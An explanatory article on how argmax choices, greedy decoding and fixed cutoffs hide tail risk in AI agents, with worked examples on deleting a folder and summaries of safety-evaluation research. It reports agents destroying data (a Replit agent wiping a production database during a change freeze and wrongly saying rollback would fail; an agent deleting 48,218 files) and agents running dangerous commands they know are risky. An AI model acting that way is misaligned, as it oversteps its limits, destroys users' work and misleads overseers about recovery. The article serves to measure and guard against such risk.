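# How turning probabilities into single actions hides tail risk in AI agents

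## What an agent knows and what it passes on

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages, and reading the result of each before acting again. Most current agents use a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A separate rule picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. After a few dozen rounds, the tokens form a complete command, perhaps one that deletes a folder. The computer that executes the command receives only the command, without the probabilities used to produce it.

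An overseer, meaning the person or program that receives the agent's output and can approve, change or stop the action, usually sees only the proposed action and not the probabilities behind it. Collapse means replacing a probability distribution (the full list of possibilities with their probabilities) with a single value before passing it on. Some collapse is unavoidable, because an agent must eventually either delete a folder or leave it alone. It becomes a problem when someone later in the process needs the discarded probabilities, since the output can be the same whether the chance of ruin is 2% or zero.

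Collapse takes three common forms. An argmax keeps the option with the highest score or probability and discards the others. A cutoff turns a probability into a yes/no warning, called a flag. For example, a system might treat a danger as present if its probability is above 5% and absent if it is below. In single-action output, the agent passes on only the action it chose, even if it carefully weighed every possibility.

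### Chances of acting and chances of harm

Two different distributions are at stake, and they are easy to confuse because both come as percentages. The behaviour distribution holds the probabilities of the different things the agent may itself say or do in a given situation. Outcome beliefs are the probabilities the agent assigns to states of the world and to the results of an action. ("Belief" is the usual word in decision theory and implies nothing about an inner life.)

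Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of deleting a certain folder, so about 30 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point would end in a deletion. This chance describes the agent's behavior and is separate from its estimate of whether deleting does harm. An agent that puts the chance of harm at 90% might still delete the folder in 3% of runs, against its own estimate, while one that puts it at 3% might delete the folder every time. Both numbers are needed to calculate how often a run destroys something that matters. With a 3% chance of deletion and an estimated 2% chance that the folder matters, this happens in 0.06% of runs, or six in 10,000, provided that the 2% is accurate and the agent deletes the folder no more often when it matters than when it doesn't.

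In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied decision models, which give a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text, and general language models prompted to do the same. Their prompts had to distinguish a preference for an action from the chance that it would lead to success. When a prompted model chose the next command in a simulated household, its instructions said that the probabilities expressed "relative preference among the options, not the probability of eventual task success". When a model scored an action in a recorded run, one question asked for the chance of success given that action, "not the probability of choosing the action".

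Their results also indicate how much a single command leaves out. In 116 situations the agent stood at the right destination holding an object that it still had to clean, heat or cool. One decision model, JEV, put 63.8% of its probability on setting the object down at once, which would leave the task unfinished, and 14.6% on steps towards the missing requirement. The simulator executes only the chosen command, so someone watching the agent put an unheated mug on the table couldn't tell that the model had given any probability to steps towards heating it.

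Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured both distributions in one agent. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. They forced an early answer at many points in its reasoning to track the probability it gave each of the four possible moves. The average probability of the move it finally made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. Meanwhile, the beliefs about the state of the grid that the researchers decoded from the model's internal activity became more spread out, or less certain. This measure of belief is not very reliable, though, because the decoder's accuracy on the agent's exact position fell from 34.8% before reasoning to 13.1% after it. When the researchers instead asked the model how uncertain it was, the uncertainty it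 reported fell as it neared a decision.

Three failures provide more direct, though anecdotal, evidence. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and chose that direction anyway. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap between knowledge and action where the stakes are higher. Language models often answer yes when asked whether a command that erases a whole machine is dangerous, but when acting as agents, they may overlook the same kind of danger or run the command themselves. An overseer therefore cannot safely infer an agent's beliefs from its actions.

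### A folder that is probably a stale copy

Suppose an agent clearing disk space finds a folder that looks like an old copy of a project. From the file names and dates, it assigns a probability of 0.98 that the folder is a stale copy and 0.02 that it holds live data. Deleting the folder gains 1 if it is stale and loses L if it is live. The agent can also ask the owner first, which yields 0.8 either way because the delay and interruption reduce the gain by 0.2.

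The standard way to compare such options is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. For deletion, that is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × L.

| Option | If stale (0.98) | If live (0.02) | Expected value, L = 5 | Expected value, L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −L | 0.88 | −19.02 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Deleting is slightly better than the other option when L = 5, equally good when L = 9, and much worse when L = 1,000. The agent's beliefs are the same in all three cases.

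Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, states the general rule. An agent makes an observation o (the names and dates), which leaves it with a probability p(s | o) for each possible state s (stale or live). If u(s, a) is the payoff of action a in state s, the value of the action is

U(a | o) = Σ p(s | o) · u(s, a), summed over all states s,

and an agent that cares only about its average result should take the action with the highest U. That last step is an argmax too, but it comes after the rule has weighed every state by what is at stake in it. Simeone also allows for "safe" actions, which give up the best possible result in exchange for a predictable one. Asking first is an action of this kind.

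The figure of −19.02 is an average, and no single deletion has that result. Over 100 such folders, 98 deletions would gain 1 each and two would lose 1,000 each, for a total of −1,902. An agent that deletes ten of these folders has about an 82% chance of doing no damage, and an owner who judged it by that record would probably be pleased.

This is tail risk, the risk from outcomes that are both improbable and very harmful. Severity matters because the same chance of live data lowers the value of deleting by only 0.10 at L = 5, but by 20 at L = 1,000. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies the idea to the behaviour of AI models. Developers typically train a model to do well on average, which may do little to control rare, very harmful actions. If such actions are rare enough, even billions of test inputs may not produce one, and the average over those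 inputs would then give them no weight.

If the agent deleted the folder anyway at L = 1,000, almost all of the loss would come from not using what it knew. Okcu and colleagues measure how far an agent's action falls short of what it could have achieved had it known the true state, and split this shortfall in two. Here the shortfall would average 20.016. Of this, 0.196 comes from not knowing whether the folder is live, and even the best choice under uncertainty would lose that much. The other 19.82 is what they call the belief-action gap, the loss from not taking the action that is best given the agent's own probabilities and payoffs.

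Agents have deleted live data. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit wiped entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on changes and wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, though he got the data back, Fortune (2025) reported. A case closer to the folder, with a worse outcome, dates from September 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relays a developer's since-deleted post saying that the agent Claude Code removed 48,218 files from a live project. The agent had been rebuilding a test environment and followed links out of it into the working files, and the project's file history could not be recovered, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. Nobody knows what probabilities, if any, either agent attached to these outcomes. The two cases illustrate that L depends heavily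 on things outside the model, above all on whether a working backup exists.

### What reaches the overseer

If the agent passes on only the state it considers most likely (the argmax), it reports "stale copy". Anyone who treats that label as certain will calculate that deleting is worth 1, more than the 0.8 from asking. The size of L makes no difference, because the calculation multiplies it by zero. The label would be the same whether the probability of a stale copy was 0.51 or 0.9999.

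A flag raised when the chance of live data reaches 5% does no better here. The chance is 2%, so the overseer gets no warning. With L = 1,000, the overseer would also get no warning at a chance of 0.01%, where deleting is worth about 0.90, or at 4.9%, where it is worth about −48. A designer can choose a cutoff with the stakes in mind, but one fixed cutoff cannot suit both the folder with a loss of 5 and the folder with a loss of 1,000.

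Tests of the agent's own behaviour often end in the same kind of yes or no. In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) object that evaluators usually run an agent once, or a handful of times, and label the results safe or unsafe, which confuses what the agent happened to do with what it could do. An agent with a 3% chance of deleting the folder would get through five test runs without a deletion about 86% of the time. Lin and colleagues instead propose a safety score. Their method searches the courses of action that are not too improbable, and the score is the share of their combined probability that belongs to safe ones. An overseer who saw a score of 0.97 would know that the agent could still act unsafely.

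An agent can weigh risks before it settles on a single action. *Agentic Router* (2026) describes an agent for network equipment that predicts the consequences of several candidate commands and ranks them before it acts. If only one connection needs repair, a command that resets all of them should get a high risk score. Because risk affects the choice, this approach has an advantage over the most-likely-state rule, but the agent submits only the top-ranked command, without its risk score.

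*CASEL* (2026) multiplies the estimated probability that a proposed action is wrong by the severity of the consequence if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It takes this expected loss into account when choosing whether the agent should act directly, verify, try the action in an isolated copy of the system, ask for clarification, seek approval or abstain. Because the expected loss is a single number, it doesn't distinguish a tail risk from a small but certain loss. A 2% chance of the worst possible consequence and a certain loss one-fiftieth as large both come out at 0.02.

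The bare message "delete" gives the overseer the least information. Suppose the agent assumes L = 5. It compares 0.88 for deleting with 0.8 for asking and recommends deletion, which is correct given that assumption. But the owner knows that the backups failed last week and that the loss would be closer to 1,000. To spot the mistake, she needs the agent's 0.02 estimate of the chance of live data, which the message omits. If she knew all the payoffs the agent had assumed, she could work out that its estimate was below one in thirty, since above that it would have asked. But that range includes both 0.01%, at which she should let the deletion go ahead, and the agent's actual estimate of 2%, at which she should stop it.

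## The most likely output and the rest of the distribution

The folder's owner did not know one of the agent's outcome beliefs. Other probabilities are lost earlier, while the software is still writing the command. These probabilities make up the behaviour distribution, and what happens to its tail depends on the decoding rule, which picks each token.

At a single step of the agent's work, the model might give a probability of 0.90 to a safe command, 0.07 to another harmless command and 0.03 to deleting the folder. Real commands run to several tokens, but each is counted as one token here to keep the arithmetic simple.

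### How decoding rules treat unlikely tokens

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, write the rule as

y_t = argmax over w of p(w | x, y_<t),

where x is the prompt, y_<t stands for the tokens written so far and w is any token that could come next. In the example, the agent issues the safe command every time. It would do the same if the chance of deletion were 0.0001, or 0.4, as long as the safe command stayed ahead.

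The other common rules draw the token at random. Temperature, written T, controls how closely the draw follows the model's own probabilities. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T), summed over all tokens j.

At T = 1, deletion stays at 3%. At T = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the three numbers become 0.81, 0.0049 and 0.0009. They sum to 0.8158, so deletion's share is 0.0009 / 0.8158, or about 0.11%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution and make unlikely tokens more likely. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which is why engineers also call greedy decoding "temperature 0".

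Top-k and top-p shorten the list of tokens before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p adds tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, and stops as soon as their total probability passes p. Both rules set the probabilities of the other tokens to zero and rescale those of the tokens they keep. With p set to 0.95, the safe command (0.90) is not enough on its own, so top-p also keeps the other harmless command, which brings the total to 0.97. Deletion can then no longer be drawn.

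| Decoding rule | Safe | Other | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 68.4% | 19.1% | 12.5% |
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.11% |
| Top-k with k = 2, temperature 1 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0 |
| Top-p 0.95, temperature 1 | 92.8% | 7.2% | 0 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Top-p removes improbable tokens, but it doesn't remove all improbable actions, because an improbable action can consist of fairly probable tokens. Suppose the agent reaches deletion through three successive choices, each with a 30% chance against 70% for a harmless alternative. The whole route has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, close to the 3% in the table. Top-p 0.95 keeps both tokens at every step, because 0.70 alone doesn't reach 0.95, so the probability of deletion stays at 2.7%.

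Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sequence because of the same multiplication. In the tree below, the agent first picks a verb and then completes the command.

| First choice | Second choice | Probability of the whole command |
|---|---|---|
| archive (0.6) | to disk A (0.4) | 0.24 |
| archive (0.6) | to disk B (0.3) | 0.18 |
| archive (0.6) | to disk C (0.3) | 0.18 |
| delete (0.4) | the whole folder (0.9) | 0.36 |
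| delete (0.4) | one file (0.1) | 0.04 |

Greedy decoding takes "archive" and then "to disk A", a command with a probability of 0.24. The most probable command is "delete the whole folder", at 0.36. Greedy decoding misses it because the probability of archiving is spread over three disks, which doesn't matter at the first step. (Joshi and colleagues overlook this when they turn to safety, where their formulas treat the greedy output as the most probable complete answer. Their argument about hidden risk survives, since it needs only that greedy decoding gives one answer and leaves out the rest.)

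This tree happens to favour the harmless command, but another could just as easily favour a harmful one. If the model gave 0.4 to "delete" and 0.2 to each of three harmless verbs, greedy decoding would begin with "delete" every time, even though the harmless verbs together held 60% of the probability. Greedy decoding is therefore not inherently cautious, because it always picks the most likely option, however small its lead.

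### Removing the tail and hiding it

A tester who runs the agent greedily on the first example will record no deletions. Whether that result is reassuring depends on how the agent runs in deployment.

If the deployed agent also decodes greedily, the test result is correct for that input, because the agent will always choose the safe command even though the model gives deleting the folder a 3% probability. If the deployed agent samples at temperature 1, it will delete the folder in about three runs in 100. Repeating the greedy test won't reveal this, because every run produces the same safe command.

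Lin and colleagues say that deployed agents almost never use greedy decoding, because sampling gives better task performance. The default settings in their experiments were a temperature of 0.6 with top-p 0.9 for Meta's Llama-3.1 models, and 0.7 with top-p 0.8 and top-k 20 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Llama settings can affect tail risks unevenly. They would eliminate the token with a 3% chance, because the lower temperature raises the safe command's probability to about 98% and top-p then excludes every other token. The route through three 30% choices would remain possible, with a probability of about 0.75%.

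Where a mistake would be serious, developers can deploy agents with greedy decoding. This prevents rare failures on a fixed input, though an agent that fails on some input will then fail on it every time. But agents seldom meet the same input twice. File names, dates and error messages change, and a small change may be enough to make deletion the most likely action. Variation in its inputs can therefore give even a greedy agent a tail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies this kind of tail in models that always decode greedily on random inputs. It estimates the probability, over inputs, that a particular token is the most likely one. In its experiments, that probability lies between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

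Temperature 0 also doesn't guarantee the same output every time. Computers round the results of additions, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add. On a busy server, that order can change with the other requests the machine is processing. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with a probability of 0.500 and "butter" with 0.499. A tiny rounding difference swaps the two, and everything after that word may differ. They cite studies in which accuracy on the same set of tasks moved by ten percentage points or more between runs at temperature 0. Rounding would never lift deletion from 0.03 past 0.90, but it could swap two harmless words early in a command or a plan, and after the new word, deletion might become the most likely action.

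### Small chances over many calls

For an agent that samples, what matters is how often it runs. If each call has a probability q of a harmful output and the calls are independent, the chance of at least one in n calls is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q = 0.1% and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, although checking each call separately would never show a risk above 0.1%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in the first example would leave a similar risk, since 0.11% per call comes to about 67% over 1,000 calls.

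Independence is a substantial assumption. The average could also be 0.1% because one input in 1,000 always leads to a harmful output and the others never do, as can happen under greedy decoding. An agent that meets 1,000 different inputs drawn at random still has a 63% chance of at least one failure. An agent that handles a single randomly drawn input 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of failing, but if it fails, it fails on all 1,000 calls.

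Far smaller probabilities matter when a service has many users. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per message would appear about 2,500 times a day.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

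Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a greedy test can miss. They gave 313 harmful queries from StrongREJECT, a standard set for testing whether models refuse, unaltered to five models trained to decline such requests. For each query, each model gave one greedy answer and 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. A separate model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

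| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy answer | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the count goes from five queries to about 232. For Olmo-3-7B, it goes from one to 56.

The right-hand column gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000. A query with a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer each time has a 63% chance of being counted, yet someone who asked it once would almost certainly get a refusal. The figures are evidence that harmful answers remain possible for many queries on which the greedy test found none, but they don't measure how often a typical user would get one.

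A second concern is that judges like this one make mistakes, as Angell and colleagues acknowledge. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, its errors alone would put about 63% of queries in the right-hand column. But if it erred equally often on every model's answers, errors could account for no more than about 17.9% of queries, because that is the total in that column for Olmo-3-7B. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% would still need another explanation.

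Repeated sampling also separated two models that tied on greedy answers, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen with up to about 1,000 samples per query, and to more queries beyond that. A developer choosing between them would need to know how often people will send each query. The order of the other three models stayed the same, so the greedy test was much better at ranking these models than at measuring their risk.

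### Searching for unsafe runs of an agent

An agent's tail is harder to sample than a chatbot's because each run may involve many turns, with replies from a tool or website in between. BOA, the search method of Lin and colleagues, treats the possible runs as a tree. It extends the model's text four tokens at a time, discards branches whose probability falls too low, sends valid tool calls to a simulated environment, and continues from the replies. It explores many branches early in a turn, then increasingly favours those that look most likely to end badly.

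The researchers tried it on 72 prompts from Agent-SafetyBench, a collection of tasks in eight categories of risk, with two Llama-3.1 models (8 and 70 billion parameters) and two Qwen2.5 models (14 and 32 billion). (The sampling scheme in the paper would give 48 prompts, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) They chose the prompts based on greedy tests, including some on which all four models had acted safely, some on which all four had acted unsafely, and the rest with mixed results. The search had ten minutes per prompt.

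The search found unsafe runs on prompts that had passed greedy testing. On the prompts that all four models had passed, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had an average safety score of 0.88, where 1 means that the search found only safe runs. Across all the prompts, its average was 0.52, and the larger Qwen model's was 0.53. These overall averages are a poor guide to ordinary use because the researchers deliberately included many prompts on which at least one model had failed.

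The paper defines the score in two ways that can give very different results, so a score of 0.88 doesn't necessarily mean that the agent would act unsafely in 12% of runs. The formal definition weights each run by its probability, but the account of the experiments describes the score as the fraction of explored runs that the judge labelled safe. If the search explores ten runs, and the five unsafe ones account for only 1% of the ten runs' combined probability, the score is 0.99 by the formal definition and 0.5 by the other. Because the search deliberately looks for unsafe branches, simply counting the runs it explored would make an agent look more dangerous than it is.

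Even the probability-weighted version does not measure how often an agent would act unsafely in deployment. It omits the runs that the search discards as too improbable, which must include some of the tail, and it depends on how far the search gets in ten minutes. It also counts tool calls with faulty syntax as safe, which makes weak models that produce many such errors look safer than they are. The most dependable results of the search are the unsafe runs themselves, together with their probabilities. Each run shows a developer that the agent can act unsafely and how it does so.

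For most models, this took about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary samples per prompt. The exception was the small Llama model, which used 92,900 tokens per prompt because it kept producing invalid tool calls and trying again.

### Information that comes back

The gap between greedy and sampled output became a research subject partly through unlearning, which means further training intended to make a model lose particular information, such as private data. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, examined a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Its greedy answers indicated that the knowledge was gone. Sampled answers still contained it. For 38% of the questions, the upper bound on the chance that the next answer would leak the information was above 10%. (An upper bound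 is the highest value reasonably compatible with the samples, so the true chance may be lower.)

They also found that, for two unlearning methods, the greedy score matched the average leakage over sampled answers but left out the spread around it. They therefore proposed a score equal to the average plus two standard deviations, which separates a model that always leaks a little from one that usually leaks nothing and occasionally leaks a lot. With harmful requests, the average could also differ from the greedy result. For one request given to three models, the mean toxicity of 1,024 sampled answers was higher than the toxicity of the greedy answer for each model. This complements the comparison by Angell and colleagues, who changed both the decoding method and the number of answers when they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 sampled ones.

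Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, made the number of attempts part of the measure. If S_1 to S_k are the leakage scores of k sampled answers to a question, then

leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)],

the expected score of the worst answer. When each score is simply 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. To estimate it, the researchers drew 200 answers per question and calculated what share of all possible groups of k answers would contain a leak. If two of the 200 leak, then leak@1 is 1% and leak@100 is about 75%.

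The researchers ran one test on a Llama model with one billion parameters, using questions about invented authors. With NPO, a common unlearning method, leak@1 was 0.206 and leak@128 was 0.745. With BLUR-NPO, the scores were 0.109 and 0.552. The researchers' own method repeatedly samples answers during training and adds those that leak to the material to be forgotten. With that method, leak@1 was 0.001 and leak@128 was only 0.041.

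Some of this increase cannot come from remembered information, because the score of a control model retrained without the data in question also rose, from 0.169 to 0.622. A model that has never seen the answer will sometimes guess it in 128 attempts, or produce something that the automatic scorer accepts. NPO's 0.745 is above the control's score, which suggests that some information remained, but BLUR-NPO's 0.552 is below it. Any measure that takes the worst of many samples can be inflated in this way, so a high score is hard to interpret without a control.

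Leakage hardly grew with the number of answers when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it grew clearly when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. This fits how top-p works. A limit of 0.2 leaves only one token whenever the leading token has more than 20% of the probability, so the model is nearly greedy at any temperature.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report that the ranking of unlearning methods was almost always the same as under greedy decoding, but their results include at least one exception. LoUK leaked less than BLUR-NPO for any number of answers up to 64 (0.049 against 0.109 for a single answer), but more at 128 (0.602 against 0.552). As with Llama and Qwen, the better choice depends on how many times someone will ask.

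### How much risk a greedy test leaves out

Joshi and colleagues condense the gap into an index. For a set of harmful prompts, let R_greedy be the share with a harmful greedy answer and R(k) the share with at least one harmful answer among k samples. The index is

I(k) = (R(k) − R_greedy) / R(k),

the fraction of the k-sample risk that a greedy test doesn't detect. At k = 8 they give 0.20 for Phi-2, a small early model, 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that more capable models look safest under greedy decoding while hiding the most risk.

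The underlying numbers support a more modest reading. DeepSeek has a higher index than Phi-2 but much lower risk, both with greedy decoding (0.03 versus 0.60) and with eight samples (0.28 versus 0.75). For five of the seven models, R(8) exceeds R_greedy by a nearly constant 0.25 to 0.27, while the index climbs from 0.45 to 0.89. The index climbs because greedy risk falls, which makes the hidden part a larger share of a smaller R(8).

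It is also not entirely clear what the numbers are, because the caption of their table refers to "our simulations". This makes them weaker evidence than the counts of Angell and colleagues. The index compares one answer with eight, so some of the gap would appear even if the single answer were sampled.

The models in all these experiments are small or old by current standards. Most have between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues' largest, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, dates from 2024. Angell and colleagues asked only single questions, and only of models that don't reason before answering. The arithmetic of repeated sampling applies to any system that samples, but the percentages could be much lower, or higher, for the frontier models that now run as agents.

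### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 queries is expensive, and it still tells little about an output with a probability of one in a million. Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for such cases. Instead of sampling from the model itself, the tester samples from a proposal, a modified version that produces the rare output more often, and then corrects for the modification. If p(y) is the probability of an output y under the original model, q(y) its probability under the proposal, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n samples is

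(1/n) Σ [p(y_i) / q(y_i)] · h(y_i), summed over the samples i.

Suppose the agent deletes the folder in 0.1% of runs, and a proposal makes every deletion 200 times as likely, so it deletes the folder in 20% of runs. Each sampled deletion then counts as 1/200, or 0.005. In 1,000 samples from the proposal, there will be about 200 deletions, so the estimate will be about 200 × 0.005 / 1,000, or 0.1%. The typical error is about 6% of the true value. With 1,000 samples from the original agent, the expected number of deletions is one, the typical error is about as large as the true value, and there is a 37% chance of seeing no deletions.

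Angell and colleagues used this method to match the estimates from their large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

It is hard to find a proposal that makes all the relevant outputs more likely, and by similar factors. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when the proposal doesn't do this. Suppose the agent has two ways of deleting the folder, each with a probability of 0.05%, and the proposal favours one and almost never takes the other. Most estimates will then be near 0.05%, half the true figure, and the samples will contain no sign of the second way. Very rarely, the proposal will take the second way, and the correction factor will be so large that the estimate rises sharply. The method is right on average over very many repetitions,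 but a single run is likely to give a wrong estimate.

Long outputs make this worse, because the correction factor for a whole output is the product of the factors for its tokens. A 5% difference per token, always in the same direction, multiplies to about 17,000 over 200 tokens. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust their proposal as they train it, pushing it towards the rare event while checking that a few samples don't dominate the estimate. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, for which they could obtain independent reference values. In their most easily checked setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included, for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion.

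The estimates are still rough. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million, made with 128 samples each, fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value on average. This is enough to distinguish a risk of one in a billion from one in a million, but often not from one in a hundred million.

Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from physics, works without modifying the model. It generates many outputs in parallel and periodically groups the unfinished texts by how close they seem to the rare event. It copies texts in sparse groups, drops some from crowded ones and adjusts the texts' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however the texts are grouped, but its precision depends heavily on the grouping. For an event with a reference probability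 of 1.24 in 100,000 in a model with 33 million parameters, the best grouping gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000 and needed roughly half as many samples as plain sampling. With random groups, 91.2% of the runs gave an estimate of exactly zero.

All three methods use the model's weights or internal activity, so a customer who can only send prompts to a company's model cannot apply them as they stand. They also estimate the probability for one input at a time, and rewording the input can change that probability greatly. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of their queries in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, the estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one query, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the worst of the 25 rephrasings.

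To deal with this, the researchers estimated the risk for many wordings and forecast the worst case among new ones. If F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. Estimates from 30% of the 7,725 rephrased queries gave good forecasts for the other 70%. Because the researchers split the queries at random, versions of the same question could appear in both groups, so requests to a deployed agent will probably be harder to forecast.

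How accurate an estimate must be depends on the consequences of an error. An estimate that is too low may let a dangerous agent through, while one that is too high uses up inspection time or blocks a useful agent. Parulekar and Liu compared two estimation methods for greedy models. When they penalised the two errors about equally, their own method had less bias and did better on two of three small models, with a near tie on the third. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

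## Cutoffs and flags that treat small probabilities as zero

The consequences of an error also determine where a cutoff belongs. Guardrails, which are programs that check an agent's proposed action before it runs, commonly return a label or a flag instead of a probability. The guardrail in *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, labels each action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. Allowed actions run. When the guardrail blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent proposes another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm and warns when the estimate crosses a threshold. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) mathematically study such a rule, which rejects any action whose probability of harm exceeds a number C.

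### Deriving a cutoff from the stakes

In the folder example, let p be the probability that the folder holds live data. Deleting is worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × L, or 1 − p(1 + L), and asking the owner is worth 0.8. Deleting is therefore at least as good as asking when

p ≤ 0.2 / (1 + L).

The cutoff is 3.3% for L = 5 and 0.02% for L = 1,000. The agent's estimate of 2% is below the first cutoff and 100 times the second.

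The formula balances the loss of 0.2 from asking about a stale folder against the loss of L + 0.8 from deleting a live one instead of asking. At the cutoff, the odds of live data equal the ratio of these losses, 0.2 / (L + 0.8), so any given cutoff is right for only one ratio. The ratio can also be calculated from the cutoff. A 5% cutoff makes sense if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless question (L = 3 for the folder), and a 1% cutoff if it is 99 times as bad (L = 19). Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, call this reverse engineering and add that the values implied by a cutoff need not be anyone's actual reason for choosing it. A designer may, for example, have picked 1% because it is a round number.

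The ratio of losses used to set a cutoff should include only the avoidable part of each loss. Kaivanto and Steel give published cost estimates for lead poisoning: $6,159 for a missed case, $4,361 for a detected one, $168 for a false alarm and $63 for a correct all-clear. Missing a case therefore adds only $1,798 to the cost of detecting it, and a false alarm adds $105 to the cost of a correct all-clear. These added costs put the cutoff at a probability of 5.5%, whereas the full costs of the two errors, $6,159 and $168, would put it at 2.7%.

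### How the base rate enters

These cutoffs apply to probabilities. Many detectors produce a raw score instead, and the designer has to decide which score should raise the flag. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that Kaivanto and Steel apply to this problem, starts from the fact that dangerous and harmless cases have overlapping scores. Let f(x | live) be the relative frequency of score x among live folders, and f(x | stale) its relative frequency among stale ones. If higher scores point more strongly to live data, the best cutoff x* satisfies

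f(x* | live) / f(x* | stale) = [P(stale) / P(live)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a score points to live data. P(live) is the base rate, the share of folders that are live. The rarer live folders are, the stronger the evidence must be to justify a flag.

Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with a test for tuberculosis. They assume throughout that a false alarm is 1/400 as bad as a missed case and that the test is equally good everywhere.

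| Population | Base rate | Likelihood ratio at the cutoff | Healthy people flagged | Cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.00 | 2% | 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.12 | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78% | 96% |

In all three populations, the test should flag a patient whose chance of having tuberculosis is above one in 401, or about 0.25%. The best score cutoff differs greatly between the populations because patients reach that chance at a different score in each.

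A detector's score cutoff may need to change between testing and use, because live folders may be more common in one than the other. Suppose a developer tunes the cutoff on a collection of folders of which half are live, then deploys the detector where 2% are. The odds that a folder is stale rise from 1 to 49, so the likelihood ratio at the cutoff should be 49 times as high. With the old cutoff, the detector will raise many flags that aren't worth the time it takes to check them. It is more dangerous if live folders are rarer in testing than in use, because the detector will then miss folders it should flag.

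### Small risks that add up

Suppose an agent takes 200 independent steps, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster. A guardrail that flags only steps with a risk above 1% would flag none of them, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

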